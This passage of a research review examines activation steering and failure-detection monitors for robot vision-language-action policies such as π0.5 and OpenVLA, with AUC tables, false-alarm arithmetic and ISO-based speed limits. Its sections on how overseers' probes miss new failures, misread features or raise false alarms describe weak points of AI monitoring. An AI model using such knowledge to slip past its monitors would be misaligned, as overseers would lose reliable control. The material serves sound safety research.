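| Formation error | 0.280 (99.5%) | 0.096 (76.4%) | 0.086 (98.5%) |
| Sightings by cameras | 3,597 (99.1%) | 1,261 (45.8%) | 1,151 (96.5%) |

All three behaviours changed at least threefold, and collisions stayed rare. Offsets alone changed the behaviours nearly as much but made the robots crash far more often, while factors alone had little effect. Feedback alone was therefore not enough, because the results also depended on the form of the edit.

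Das and colleagues also tried fixed methods on the same policy. Adding a fixed SAE direction raised the formation error to 0.466 and left only 22.3% of episodes free of collisions. The probe-based method of Buurmeijer and colleagues did less harm, leaving 95.8% of episodes free of collisions, but it also raised the formation error, to 0.315. A poor fit between method and task may explain part of this, because a robot has to react to its neighbours to hold a formation.

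Restricting the edit to a few features also helped. When the steering network could change all 30 numbers in the activation directly, 12.7% of the robots reached their goals safely, compared with 99.4% when it used the SAE. Inserting the SAE without steering hardly affected the flights, so this policy doesn't have OpenVLA's problem with reconstruction errors.

The method ran 100 times per second on the microcontrollers of real Crazyflie quadrotors and kept four of them together as they flew around an obstacle. A large VLA is a harder case because its activations have a thousand numbers or more, and it may carry out a whole chunk of actions before it takes in a new image. Das and colleagues haven't tested their method on VLAs, and they give no guarantee that the edited system remains stable.

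### Simple directions on unfamiliar tasks

Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026) achieved their gains in *RoboIRS* without feedback or conceptors. They used a fully trained π0.5 on LIBERO-PRO, a version of LIBERO with changes such as new backgrounds and swapped object positions. They chose 15 tasks on which the policy succeeded between about 10% and 85% of the time, and collected up to ten successes and ten failures for each.

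For every layer and action position in the action expert, they trained a linear classifier to predict failure. The classifier's weights became the steering direction v:

h′ = h + sα(‖h‖/‖v‖)v

The strength α sets how far the edit moves the activation, as a fraction of the activation's length. The sign s is +1 or −1. In each layer, the researchers edited only the action position whose classifier was most accurate, and only at the last refinement step. They tried strengths from 0.03 to 0.2 in 20 rollouts per task, then ran the best one 150 times.

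| Method | Average success |
|---|---|
| No steering | 44.4% |
| Random direction | 44.0% |
| Choosing the best of 16 sampled action chunks | 58.6% |
| Difference in means | 62.6% |
| Classifier direction (RoboIRS) | 66.2% |

Twelve of the 15 tasks improved. Choosing among sampled chunks took eight times as long as steering and did worse on average, though it did better on seven tasks. On a real arm, successes rose from 12 to 22 in 50 attempts to remove a memory module from a motherboard, and from 6 to 16 in 50 attempts to unplug a USB connector. The success rate of Cosmos Policy, which generates actions with a video model, rose from 35.4% to 55.4% over eight simulated tasks.

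Part of the benefit came from making a small edit at the last refinement step. Editing that step alone gave 66.2%, compared with 59.3% for editing all ten. At the last step, the policy adds only a tenth of the expert's output to the action, so the edit has a limited effect, and no later step can amplify or erase it.

The sign s is harder to explain. The classifiers predict failure, so s = −1 should push activations towards success. Lei and colleagues chose the sign by trial, and in six of the 15 tasks they used +1, which pushes activations towards the side the classifier labels as failure. Those six tasks gained 29 points on average, compared with 17 for the other nine. Both real-robot tasks also used +1.

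Lei and colleagues suggest that a direction may represent a quantity that some tasks need more of and others need less of. Another explanation is that steering along a probe's direction can push the policy the wrong way even when the probe is accurate, as in the mug experiments of Jeong and colleagues. Either way, the results show that these directions affect success, but not that the edits move the policy towards its successful states.

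### Why linear directions help here but not in DiMaS

Linear edits mostly failed to control π0.5's speed in the DiMaS experiments, but Lei and colleagues improved the same model with equally simple edits. Edit strength may explain part of the difference. The linear method that Khayatan and colleagues tried in the action expert made only small shifts, whereas Lei and colleagues searched for the best strength on each task.

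The same difference may explain why linear addition did poorly in the COAST experiments, where the added vector was at most 1 unit long. If each of the 1,024 numbers in one of π0.5's activations were about 1 in size, the activation would have a length of 32, and the edit would move it by only 3%, the weakest strength that Lei and colleagues tried. If the numbers were larger, the edit would be weaker still. In RoboIRS, a difference-in-means vector raised success by 18 points, compared with 2 to 10 for π0.5 in the COAST experiments, though the tasks and training also differed.

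The goals also differ, because steering for speed must change the speed and leave the rest of the movement good enough to finish the task, while steering for success may change the movement in any way that helps. On one LIBERO-PRO task, for example, the unsteered robot often picked up butter instead of alphabet soup. Steering usually made it pick up the soup, and it didn't matter whether the hand also moved a little faster or higher.

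RoboIRS could also fit its edit to each task's typical mistake, and its directions didn't always transfer to other tasks. A direction from one bowl task raised success on another from 62% to 86%, probably because the robot failed at both by grasping the bowl inaccurately. But the direction that stopped the robot from confusing soup with butter lowered success to 46% on a task where it confused soup with salad dressing. DiMaS faced a harder test because Khayatan and colleagues wanted its maps to change speed on tasks they hadn't used to build the maps.

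### Steering for success against steering for style

Steering may work better when the target is something the policy already does, which could reconcile the results. A policy that succeeds 44% of the time already produces good movements, so steering only has to make them more common, but a policy that almost never lifts a bowl 20 cm may have no reliable way to do so.

*Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies by Steering Them* (2026) formalizes this idea. Its method adds offsets to the action positions at each refinement step. The paper argues that this only moves probability among the action chunks that the policy can already produce, so a chunk with zero probability stays at zero. This excludes very little in practice, because a smooth flow that starts from Gaussian noise gives almost every action some tiny probability. The question is then how large an increase in probability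 the policy can tolerate. For example, raising the probability of a good grasp from 40% to 80% only doubles it, while raising that of a rare grasp from 0.1% to 80% takes an 800-fold increase.

Direct evidence shows that policies often have better actions available than the ones they take. In *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict future success from π0.5's activations, then used them to choose among the policy's sampled actions. This raised success at pushing a plate from 26.7% to 44.3% without editing the activations. Not every task improved, so either the samples don't always include good actions or the probes can't always recognise them.

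Some results on movement style also fit the idea. Steering a robot to slow down or lower its hand, as it already does when grasping, has generally worked better than steering it to speed up or raise its hand.

Other results count against a strict version of this claim. Buurmeijer and colleagues steered π0.5 to lift objects to heights it seldom reached without steering, and task success stayed high. The quadrotors avoided cameras that were absent from the policy's training, but they did so by combining turns and changes of speed that the policy could already make. A policy may therefore tolerate a new behaviour made up of familiar movements.

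COAST is another borderline case. It applied a gate to four MetaWorld tasks on which π0-FAST had failed all 16 rollouts, and fitted the gate only to those failures. Success reached 38% on one task, 12% and 6% on two others, and stayed at zero on the last. These were the best results of a sweep, and 16 failures don't rule out a true success rate of up to about 17%. Still, a gate can apparently make a rare success much more common without being fitted to any successful examples.

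There is also a simpler explanation, which doesn't depend on what the policy already does. Suppose that a policy succeeds with probability p, and that an edit rescues a share r of its failures and spoils a share q of its successes. The change in the success rate is:

r(1 − p) − qp

If an edit turns 20% of failures into successes and 20% of successes into failures, it raises the success rate by 12 points for a policy that originally succeeds 20% of the time, but lowers it by about 19 points for one that succeeds 97% of the time. Most tests of steering for success used weak policies, while many tests of steering for style used policies that rarely failed, so the same edit could look helpful in the first kind of test and harmful in the second.

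COAST's random gates show this pattern. On the ten of 26 MetaWorld tasks for which the paper lists results, the unsteered policy succeeded 36% of the time, compared with 50% for linear addition, 61% for random gates and 79% for COAST. The averages for all 26 tasks imply that random gates lowered success on the other 16 from about 70% to about 51%. Luck in the small samples probably contributed to the pattern, because an unusually bad first run on a task tends to be followed by a better one.

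Researchers would have to test edits on policies with the same unsteered success rate to separate these explanations. They could record how often one well-trained policy moves at each speed, then steer it towards common and rare speeds with edits of equal size at the same layer. If steering towards rare speeds reduced success no more than steering towards common ones, the idea that edits towards familiar behaviour do less harm would be wrong. That idea would also be doubtful if edits towards success harmed a nearly perfect policy as much as edits towards an unusual style did.

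COAST partly tests that last point. It applied gates fitted only to successful rollouts on 18 MetaWorld tasks where π0.5 already averaged 98% success, and success never fell below its unsteered level. But the paper reports only the best of six settings for each task, so the other settings may have lowered success.

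## Can overseers read a policy's activations without changing them?

Yes, software can copy a policy's activations while the robot works and analyse the copy without affecting the robot's movement. A monitor can also compute an SAE's features this way, although OpenVLA stopped working when researchers replaced its activations with SAE reconstructions. Reading activations also takes little time. The probe in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) added 0.12 milliseconds to each 54-millisecond run of Nvidia's GR00T N1.7.

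A monitor can still miss failures, warn too late, or raise so many false alarms that people ignore it. Existing probes detect failures fairly well on tasks like those they were trained on, but much less well on new tasks.

### How well a probe separates failures from successes

Researchers usually grade failure detectors by AUC, the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the alarm threshold changes. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen failed rollout gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. If three failed rollouts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two successful ones score 0.5 and 0.2, the failed rollout scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

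Grant and colleagues predicted success from π0.5's action expert with an AUC of 0.93, and from OpenVLA-OFT with an AUC of 0.97 on LIBERO-10. For GR00T N1.5 they report an accuracy of 96.4%, which is harder to interpret. In one of their tests, the unedited GR00T succeeded in about 90% of rollouts. At that rate, a detector that always predicted success would be about 90% accurate, but its AUC would be 0.5 because every rollout would get the same score.

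A probe can also detect information that the policy doesn't act on. Grant and colleagues used a classifier that identified the type of instruction given to π0.5 with 99.3% accuracy, yet in scenes with one obvious task the robot behaved much the same whatever the instruction was. An overseer who reads "don't pick up the bowl" in the activations there can't conclude that the robot will leave the bowl alone. This matters more for explaining failure than for predicting it, because a signal can predict failure without causing it.

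### Detecting and explaining failures with SAE features

In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) built a monitor called MIND. They trained sparse autoencoders on each policy's activations and named a feature after a fact, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next", if the fact was true at least 90% of the times the feature fired. At each step, MIND records whether each named feature is active, how often it was active over the last 4, 16 and 64 frames, and how often it switched on or off. For most policies, a logistic regression converts these numbers into a risk score. MIND raises an alarm when the score stays above a threshold for three frames. The researchers set the threshold so that about 5% of the successful rollouts used for fitting would trigger an alarm.

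For OpenVLA, they fitted the monitor on nine tasks from each LIBERO suite, using 12 of 20 starting arrangements, and tested it on the other eight arrangements and on a tenth task. Because π0.5 rarely failed, they moved and rotated the objects until 30% of attempts failed, then tested the monitor on new arrangements. They also tested LingBot-VLA, which has an action expert, and π0.5 on a real arm. The table gives AUCs for MIND and for a similar monitor that reads the full activations. The figures in brackets are the share of successful rollouts that set off a false alarm.

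| Policy and tasks | Named features (MIND) | Full activations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Spatial | 1.00 (3%) | 1.00 (2%) |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Object | 0.89 (5%) | 0.91 (7%) |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | 0.92 (5%) | 0.92 (7%) |
| π0.5, four LIBERO tasks | 0.991 (3%) | 0.988 (6%) |
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 0.58 (4%) | 0.60 (4%) |
| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | 0.72 (2%) | 0.63 (3%) |
| π0.5, real arm, pot and lid on a stove | 0.70 (13%) | 0.74 (13%) |
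| π0.5, real arm, stacking cups | 0.60 (0%) | 0.61 (13%) |

In simulation, MIND caught 99% of π0.5's 77 test failures, compared with 95% using the full activations. The two AUCs are too close to show which is better, so the main advantage of the named features is that people can interpret them.

MIND mostly detects failures after they have begun. The median alarm came 10 steps after the failure started on π0.5 and 17 to 28 steps after on OpenVLA. Ahmed and colleagues count a failure as starting when the robot last dropped the object, or at the step by which 90% of successful rollouts had reached a stage that the failed one never reached, whichever came first. MIND was faster than a simple rule that raises an alarm when an attempt outlasts 95% of successful ones, which took 49 to 158 steps. On LingBot-VLA, the researchers scored only the opening frames, and most pot-lifting failures came later.

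The evidence from the real arm is weak because the margins of error on both tasks include chance performance. The best of several variants planned in advance reached an AUC of 0.84 on the stove task. It caught 8 of 11 failures, a median of two seconds before the operator stopped the robot, and raised a false alarm in one of eight successes. That result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate from under 1% to about 53%.

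To explain an alarm, MIND calculates how much each named concept contributed to the risk score. A language model then writes a note, for example that the feature for closing the gripper activated but the one for a grasped bowl never did. The notes identified the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures, about a third of π0.5's failures in simulation, and 3 of 8 failures on the real arm. A fixed rule applied to the same records did about as well, so the records probably lack the information needed to distinguish the types of failure.

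A feature's name can accurately describe the movement it predicts and still mislead an overseer about the effect of changing it. One π0.5 feature reliably predicted movement in a certain direction, but holding it at a high value reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%. An overseer who assumed the feature caused the movement would have expected an increase.

### Warning before the point of no return

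A warning of failure is most useful while the robot can still recover. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, looked for such early warnings in 500 OpenVLA rollouts on LIBERO-10, of which 51.6% succeeded. Their detector, a logistic regression, predicted the outcome at each timestep from SAE features in the network's first layer, averaged over the image positions and the previous 40 steps. They fitted it on 324 rollouts, calibrated it on 81 and tested it on the remaining 95.

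To find out when a failure became unavoidable, they restored saved simulator states and let OpenVLA, with some randomness in its actions, try again from each one, usually four times. They placed the point of no return where attempts from later states almost never succeeded. The estimate is rough because there were so few attempts per state, and those from late states often ran out of time.

On all the test data, the AUC was 0.81 with SAE features and 0.80 with raw activations. Before the point of no return, it was 0.71 with SAE features (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.79). The table shows the tradeoff between missed failures and false alarms at different thresholds.

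| Alarm threshold | Failures with a warning in time | Successes with a false alarm | Median warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | 64% | 190 steps |
| 0.7 | 55% | 25% | 160 steps |
| 0.9 | 33% | 14% | 70 steps |

Some of this performance may come from recognising hard tasks. OpenVLA's success rate ranged from 12% for putting two moka pots on a stove to 80% for putting away a book, and the test rollouts came from the same ten tasks as the other rollouts. A detector that recognised only the task and used that task's failure rate as its risk score would have an AUC of about 0.70 across the 500 rollouts. That is close to the 0.71 measured before the point of no return and to the 0.68 that the SAE features achieved in the first 80 steps. Rogers and colleagues compared their detector only with raw activations and with always predicting the more common outcome, so they did not rule out this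 explanation.

The same problem affects individual features. Of the 30 rollouts in which feature 467 was most active, 29 failed, but all 30 came from the moka-pot task, where about 26 would be expected to fail anyway. Feature 480 is more convincing because its top 30 rollouts, of which 29 also failed, came from four tasks, and it was often strongly active while the robot hovered almost motionless near an object.

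### Activations compared with actions

An overseer can also watch the robot's actions or camera images without looking inside the network. Neither of these two studies used such a baseline, but *VLA-Scope* (Zhu, Liu and Liu, 2026) included one based on actions. The study ran OpenVLA 1,400 times on LIBERO-Spatial with changes to the background, camera, instruction, lighting, image noise, object layout or robot's starting position, and predicted failures on each task with a detector fitted on the other nine. The table gives the AUC after 60 actions. The "type of change" is a guess based on the network's representation of the first image and instruction.

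| What the detector used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Actions | 0.776 |
| Actions and type of change | 0.791 |
| Activations and type of change | 0.834 |
| All three | 0.850 |

Activations therefore add useful information, but actions alone provide much of the signal. Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Podolinsky and colleagues report a failure detector that uses only camera images, so a separate vision model might do just as well.

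The false-alarm rate also depends on how a system counts alarms. At step 60, the full detector flagged 70.7% of eventual failures and 12.5% of eventual successes. But by then, 50.7% of the successful rollouts had crossed the threshold at least once, so a robot that stopped at the first alarm would have interrupted about half of its successful attempts.

### False alarms when failures are rare

These tests contain many failures, whereas a robot in use may seldom fail. The share of alarms that are right depends on the failure rate p, the detection rate D and the false-alarm rate F, according to Bayes' rule, which Podolinsky and colleagues apply to failure detectors:

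share of alarms that are right = pD / (pD + (1 − p)F)

Suppose a robot fails in 2% of rollouts, and its detector catches 90% of failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of successes. In 10,000 rollouts, the detector catches 180 of the 200 failures and raises false alarms in 490 of the 9,800 successes. Only 180 of its 670 alarms, or about 27%, are correct.

The share of MIND's alarms for π0.5 that are correct also depends on how often the policy fails. In the simulated test, almost half the rollouts failed and about 96% of the alarms were correct. If only 2% of rollouts failed, with the same detection and false-alarm rates, about 40% of the alarms would be correct.

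If a policy fails in 2% of rollouts, a detector that catches 90% of failures would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.2% for 90% of its alarms to be correct. Confirming this rate would take about 1,500 successful rollouts without a false alarm, but the π0.5 test had 88. A higher false-alarm rate may still be tolerable if an alarm only pauses the robot briefly.

### New tasks, cameras, robots and failures

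Podolinsky and colleagues tested how well failure detection carries over to new tasks. Their probe, VLA-TuG, reads the backbone's activations over time and learns only from the part of each failed rollout before the failure. They measured the share of failures it caught by the time of failure, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. Raising alarms at random when a rollout starts would score 20%.

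| Test | VLA-TuG, familiar tasks | VLA-TuG, new tasks | Best action-based detector, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO-10 | 75.1% | 47.9% | 36.4% |
| GR00T N1.7, new tasks | 67.9% | 40.2% | 28.0% |
| GR00T N1.7, new skills | 67.8% | 39.0% | 21.5% |
| Real robot | 47.6% | 25.8% | not tested |

Activations did better than actions here too, but on new real-world tasks the probe barely beat random alarms. The researchers chose thresholds meant to give a statistical guarantee that both false alarms and missed failures would stay within set limits. On familiar tasks, the limits held in every run where the method found such a threshold. On new tasks, the false-alarm limit held in only 40% to 86% of those runs, depending on the limit.

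There is less evidence about new cameras. Zhu and colleagues included camera changes, but they fitted their detector on data with the same seven kinds of change, so the test covers new tasks but no new kinds of change. None of these studies moved a probe from one type of robot to another.

A new version of a policy may also need a new probe. When Grant and colleagues compared OpenVLA with OpenVLA-OFT, the average activations were almost identical in layers 1 to 15 (cosine similarity above 0.999), but similarity fell to 0.92–0.94 in the last layer. Retraining is therefore more likely to degrade a probe on a late layer than one on an early layer.

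A probe fitted on known failures can miss new kinds entirely. In the cup-stacking task, the best variant of MIND caught all six attempts that failed on the second cup but none of the four that failed on the first, which ended before the robot reached any state the monitor had learned to recognise. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models (2026)* notes the same limit in detectors trained on labelled failures, and instead uses disagreement between slightly altered copies of the policy. The detector in *VLA-FAIL* (2026) also needs no examples of failure. It measures how far the last layer's activations are from those in the fine-tuning data, and whether overlapping action chunks agree.

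Such methods could catch new kinds of failure, but policies often succeed in unfamiliar situations. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, 751 of the 1,400 altered rollouts succeeded, so an alarm for every unfamiliar scene would often be wrong. Failure rates ranged from 27.5% for layout changes to 77.5% for camera changes.

### From reading to acting

A Stanford course project tried to use a probe's failure predictions to trigger corrections. The students fitted the probe to SmolVLA's action expert, using 5,117 simulated rollouts, some with noisy actions, blurred images, shifted cameras or disturbed joints. The probe predicted failure within the next 30 steps with an AUC of about 0.92. When the predicted risk rose above 0.90, a second network added a correction to one layer until the risk had stayed below 0.55 for three steps.

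The system didn't improve success overall. With noisy actions, SmolVLA completed 43 of 50 rollouts without the corrections and 38 with them. Success rose by 10 percentage points on two tasks and fell by 20 to 30 on the other three. In an earlier test with all four kinds of disturbance and different settings, it completed 73 of 90 rollouts without corrections and 71 with them. These samples are too small to show that the corrections reduced success, but they provide no evidence of a benefit.

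The students blame the timing of the corrections, because the system often corrected SmolVLA when it would have succeeded anyway. In the final test with noisy actions, the trigger's detection rate was 5.5%, lower than its false-alarm rate of 11.9%, even though the probe had a high AUC on recorded data. This is possibly because each correction changes the robot's later movements and camera images, which changes the activations the probe reads next. Once a probe's output controls an edit, the probe no longer works under the conditions in which the researchers measured its accuracy.

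## Which oversight uses of steering are safe when small errors cause failure?

Steering is safe for experiments in simulation, where a bad edit can't hurt anyone. It is unsafe as the only means of enforcing a hard limit, such as a minimum distance from people. Other uses can be worthwhile if people test the edit on the actual task and something outside the network limits the damage when the edit goes wrong.

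| Use | If the steering goes wrong | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Testing what a feature does, in simulation | a simulated robot fails, and researchers may draw a wrong conclusion | safe |
| Making movement slower or higher | the robot may drop, spill or hit something | only in a tested range, with outside limits |
| Raising task success | the robot may fail in new and costlier ways | worthwhile if the policy often fails and failures are cheap |
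| Steering a text planner above the motor policy | the robot may competently do the wrong thing | promising but little tested |
| Keeping away from a person | the robot may injure someone | unsafe |

### Stopping and slowing down can be dangerous

Refusing is a fairly harmless default for a language model. If steering garbles a chatbot's answer, the operator can discard the text, return a refusal and run the model again without steering. The discarded text does no harm, although a refusal is a problem for someone who urgently needs the answer.

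A robot may have no safe default, such as stopping, because gravity and momentum keep acting while the software computes its next action. An arm that loses power can drop its load, and one that freezes can leave a pan over a lit burner or trap someone's hand. Steering can also make a robot freeze, since damaged activations have made some policies stop moving.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers these hazards in ISO 10218, its safety standard for industrial robots, which it revised in February 2025. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) explains that the new edition requires an arm to hold a safe position if the power fails and addresses the dangers of gravity and stored energy. The part on complete installations (ISO, 2025) also covers falling hazards and moving an arm without drive power, which may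 be the only way to free a trapped person.

Slow movement isn't always safe either. A slow arm hits less hard, but it spends longer in people's way and holds a hot pan for longer. Lifting an object higher helps it clear obstacles but makes a drop worse, since an object lands at 1.4 metres per second after falling 10 cm and at 2.4 after falling 30 cm. The safe default therefore depends on what the robot is doing. It can usually stop if its hand is empty, but if it is carrying a full cup, it may need to put the cup down first.

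### How much testing does a safety claim need?

Suppose a steered robot fails with probability p in each rollout. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent rollouts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

For n = 30, the number of bowl-lifting rollouts that all succeeded, the exact bound is about 9.5%.

| Failure rate to rule out | Rollouts needed, all without failure | Time at 30 seconds each |
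|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 15 minutes |
| 1% | 299 | 2.5 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 25 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 10 days |

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so ruling out a 1% failure rate would then take about 470 rollouts.

Choosing the best of many steering strengths also weakens this evidence. If ten strengths all have a true failure rate of 10% and researchers run each one 30 times, there is a 35% chance that at least one shows no failures. Researchers therefore need to test the chosen strength on new rollouts.

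Most policies sometimes fail without steering, so calling steering safe often means only that it makes them no worse. Suppose a policy succeeds 90% of the time with or without steering. Researchers need about 450 rollouts with steering and 450 without to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that steering lowers the success rate by less than five percentage points. Using the same starting arrangements for both sets of rollouts can reduce that number.

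These calculations assume that the test resembles the robot's later work. Thousands of rollouts in one simulator share the same physics and much the same objects, cameras and lighting, so they don't bound the failure rate in a new kitchen. To show with 95% confidence that an edit causes trouble in at most 5% of kitchens, one would need to test it in 59 randomly chosen kitchens and find no trouble in any. Task success also doesn't fully measure safety. LIBERO checks whether the objects reach the required state, so a rollout can count as a success even if the arm hit something on the way.

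### Causal tests in simulation

The best way to find out whether a policy uses a feature is to edit the feature and watch what changes, and a simulator is the right place to do this. Removing one feature from π0.5's action expert made nearly every simulated rollout fail. The same test on a real arm could have damaged the robot or injured someone.

The main risk is drawing a wrong conclusion. Grant and colleagues, for example, got exaggerated effects by editing the wrong point in the network. Controls such as random edits of equal size reduce that risk, but even then a collapse shows only that the policy needs the feature. Jin and colleagues interpret the failures in π0.5's expert as a sign of broad sensitivity, not as evidence that each feature controls one particular event. An edit that works in simulation still needs separate tests before anyone tries it on hardware.

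### Slower or higher movement

Steering can change how a robot moves without stopping it from finishing the task. When steered, π0.5 lifted bowls several centimetres higher without failing, and DiMaS slowed its movements with little loss of success on shorter tasks.

A range of steering strengths that is safe for one task or instruction may not be safe for another. Steering one feature made a robot raise a bowl under the normal instruction but lower it under an unrelated one. Operators should therefore test the edit with the same policy version and instructions that the robot will use, in every phase of the task. The software should cap the strength at the highest tested value and turn steering off when the robot starts an untested task.

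A conventional controller is a simpler way to reduce speed, because it can follow the planned path more slowly without editing the network and can measure whether the arm slowed down. Steering makes more sense for choices such as how to grip a mug. In either case, steering is suitable only for preferences. If someone would get hurt when the robot fails to slow down, the robot needs a separate speed limit.

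### Raising task success, and the case against caution

An unsteered policy can also drop things and hit people, so not steering isn't always safer. In *Flow Control*, Kao, Chan and Wang (2026) tested π0.5-DROID, the version of π0.5 fine-tuned on the DROID recordings, on stacking three cups. It succeeded in only 48% of attempts and often failed by knocking cups over. If steering prevents many such failures, that is a reason to use it.

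Whether steering reduces harm depends on how bad the remaining failures are. In the RoboIRS experiments, steering cut the average failure rate from 55.6% to 33.8%. Suppose an unsteered failure does 1 unit of harm and a steered one does c units. The expected harm per attempt changes from 0.556 to 0.338c, so steering helps only if c is below about 1.6. If the unsteered robot misses a cup and the steered one sometimes crushes it, the steered policy could be worse despite its higher success rate. Testers should record drops, collisions and contact forces as well as successes.

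The case for steering is weaker when a policy rarely fails. Suppose an edit cuts the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. Researchers would need about 3,700 rollouts of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% level. A smaller test could miss the benefit, or fail to show that an edit had made things worse. Edits fitted to one task can also do harm on another, as one did in the RoboIRS experiments.

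Steering should also be compared with other ways to improve the policy, such as fine-tuning. Kao and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5-DROID on 60 successful attempts in which a person had guided it. The fine-tuned policy stacked the cups every time in their test, and the average time fell from 50 to 22 seconds. Fine-tuning needs its own safety tests, and it often lowered success in the COAST experiments, which used only 15 rollouts per task. But where enough good examples exist, it may remove the need for a steering edit at every step.

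Steering for success is therefore reasonable for a policy that often fails at a task such as sorting soft toys, where a new kind of failure would do little harm, but it is hard to justify for a reliable policy that handles glass near people.

### Steering a text planner

In some robots, a language model acts as a planner that writes short commands, and a separate motor policy carries them out. Steering the planner does not directly edit the motor policy's activations, so a bad edit produces a bad command rather than a distorted movement. Ordinary software can check the command before the robot moves, reject it if it is garbled or forbidden, and rerun the planner with steering off.

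Software checks on a model's text can guard against steering errors only if the part being steered is separate from the part that controls movement. In π0.5, the action expert reads the backbone's activations directly, so an edit in the backbone can change the movement without changing any text that software could check.

The closest test of such steering is the navigation experiment by Makowski and colleagues, in which an edit made a policy write out its reasoning more often. But that policy used one network for both reasoning and commands, and the experiment did not measure safety. Prompting often works better than steering in chatbots, which suggests trying a prompt first. The remaining danger is a fluent but wrong plan. For example, a check for forbidden words would pass "put the cup on the shelf" even if the shelf were full.

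### Guidance through language or starting noise

People can also guide a robot through inputs that its policy already accepts. Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, trained policies to follow much more detailed commands than usual. They used other AI models to expand 38,000 task labels into nearly two million commands, including whole tasks ("put the carrot in the pot"), single movements ("move left") and actions at positions in the camera image ("grasp the object at [x, y]").

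When a person chose the commands and waited at least two seconds between them, the robot completed nearly every task. Each type of command worked best in different situations. For example, pointing to a position helped with unfamiliar objects because the policy could grasp them even if it couldn't identify them by name. Gemini 3.0 also did better as the planner when it could use every type of command than when it could only name subtasks. It could detect that the robot had reached for the wrong object and switch to another type of command.

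The policy tended to turn commands into movements that made sense in the scene. When told to "move left", it moved left towards an object rather than moving left regardless of what was there. This makes a careless command less likely to cause a strange movement, but a command to stay on the left doesn't guarantee that the policy will stay there. Chen and colleagues measured progress on tasks, not safety.

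Flow control, a method from Kao and colleagues, guides a policy by changing its starting noise. A person presses a key for one of six directions, and software converts the keypress into joint movements that replace the random noise in the early part of the action chunk. The action expert then runs its usual ten refinement steps, which turn the crude input into a movement like those in its training data.

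In a test with two blocks and an ambiguous instruction, the unsteered policy chose the right block 85% of the time. With a constant push to the left, it chose the left block in nearly every attempt. The push continued while the arm carried the block back to the right, but the policy still placed it correctly because the refinement steps overrode the push when only one movement made sense.

Kao and colleagues then asked 16 people to guide the robot, each making ten attempts per task:

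| Task | Success alone | Success with guidance | Time alone | Time with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the red marker in a bowl | 53.3% | 99.4% | 14.5 s | 13.3 s |
| Stack three cups | 48.0% | 87.7% | 50.3 s | 35.2 s |

The gain comes from both the method and the person who watched every attempt and could see which marker was red. The marker result is consistent with 159 successes in 160 attempts, so the true failure rate could still be about 3%.

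A mistaken key press is less dangerous than a mistaken edit inside the expert because the policy can correct it. But the policy can also override a correct key press. Kao and colleagues acknowledge that the person's input has little effect once the policy has committed to a goal. Flow control can help a person choose between reasonable actions, but it can't replace an emergency stop. It also works only with policies that use flow matching.

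### Hard limits belong outside the network

Steering can't guarantee that a robot stays away from a person, because even a probe-based edit guarantees only the probe's reading. Even if steering never failed in the largest experiments, its true failure rate could still be far too high for preventing injuries.

A safeguard outside the network checks the command or the movement, so it works the same way whether the error came from steering or from the policy. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) concludes that VLAs in industry need certified safety mechanisms, supervisory control and emergency stops.

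One common safeguard limits an arm's speed according to its distance from a person:

v_max = √(v_h² + (aT)² + 2a(d − C)) − aT − v_h

Here d is the current distance, C is the minimum allowed distance, v_h is the person's approach speed, T is the robot's reaction time, and a is its braking deceleration. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) uses C = 0.25 m, v_h = 1.6 m/s, T = 0.15 s and a = 2.5 m/s². With these values, the arm may approach at up to 1.41 m/s from two metres away and 0.57 m/s from one metre, but must almost stop at half a metre.

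This rule can stop a robot more often than necessary, because it assumes that the person keeps approaching at a constant speed. Parma and colleagues instead predict the smallest distance, d_min, that would occur if the robot braked now, using the person's measured speed and acceleration. Their safety margin is h = d_min − C, and a filter allows only commands that satisfy:

dh/dt ≥ −γh

With γ set to 9.65 per second, the filter lets a 10 cm margin shrink at up to 97 cm per second, but a 1 cm margin at no more than 9.7 cm per second. The robot therefore has to slow its approach as the margin shrinks. The filter checks this limit 500 times per second and changes a command only as much as needed to meet it.

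They compared three controllers on a repeated pick-and-place path, using the same recorded human movements, for 15,000 simulated seconds:

| Controller | Laps completed | Path points reached |
|---|---|---|
| Standard speed limit | 41 | 100% |
| Filter that lets the arm leave its path | 994 | 63% |
| Filter that slows the arm and keeps it near its path | 789 | 93% |

The better filter made the robot far more productive, but it doesn't guarantee protection. In a test on a real UR10e arm, a person sometimes approached so quickly that the margin became negative while the arm was still moving towards them, because the arm could not reverse at once. A larger C would help, but it would also slow the arm down more. When no command satisfies the constraints, the controller brakes as hard as it can, which is sensible next to a person but might cause a spill if the arm is carrying a pot of hot soup.

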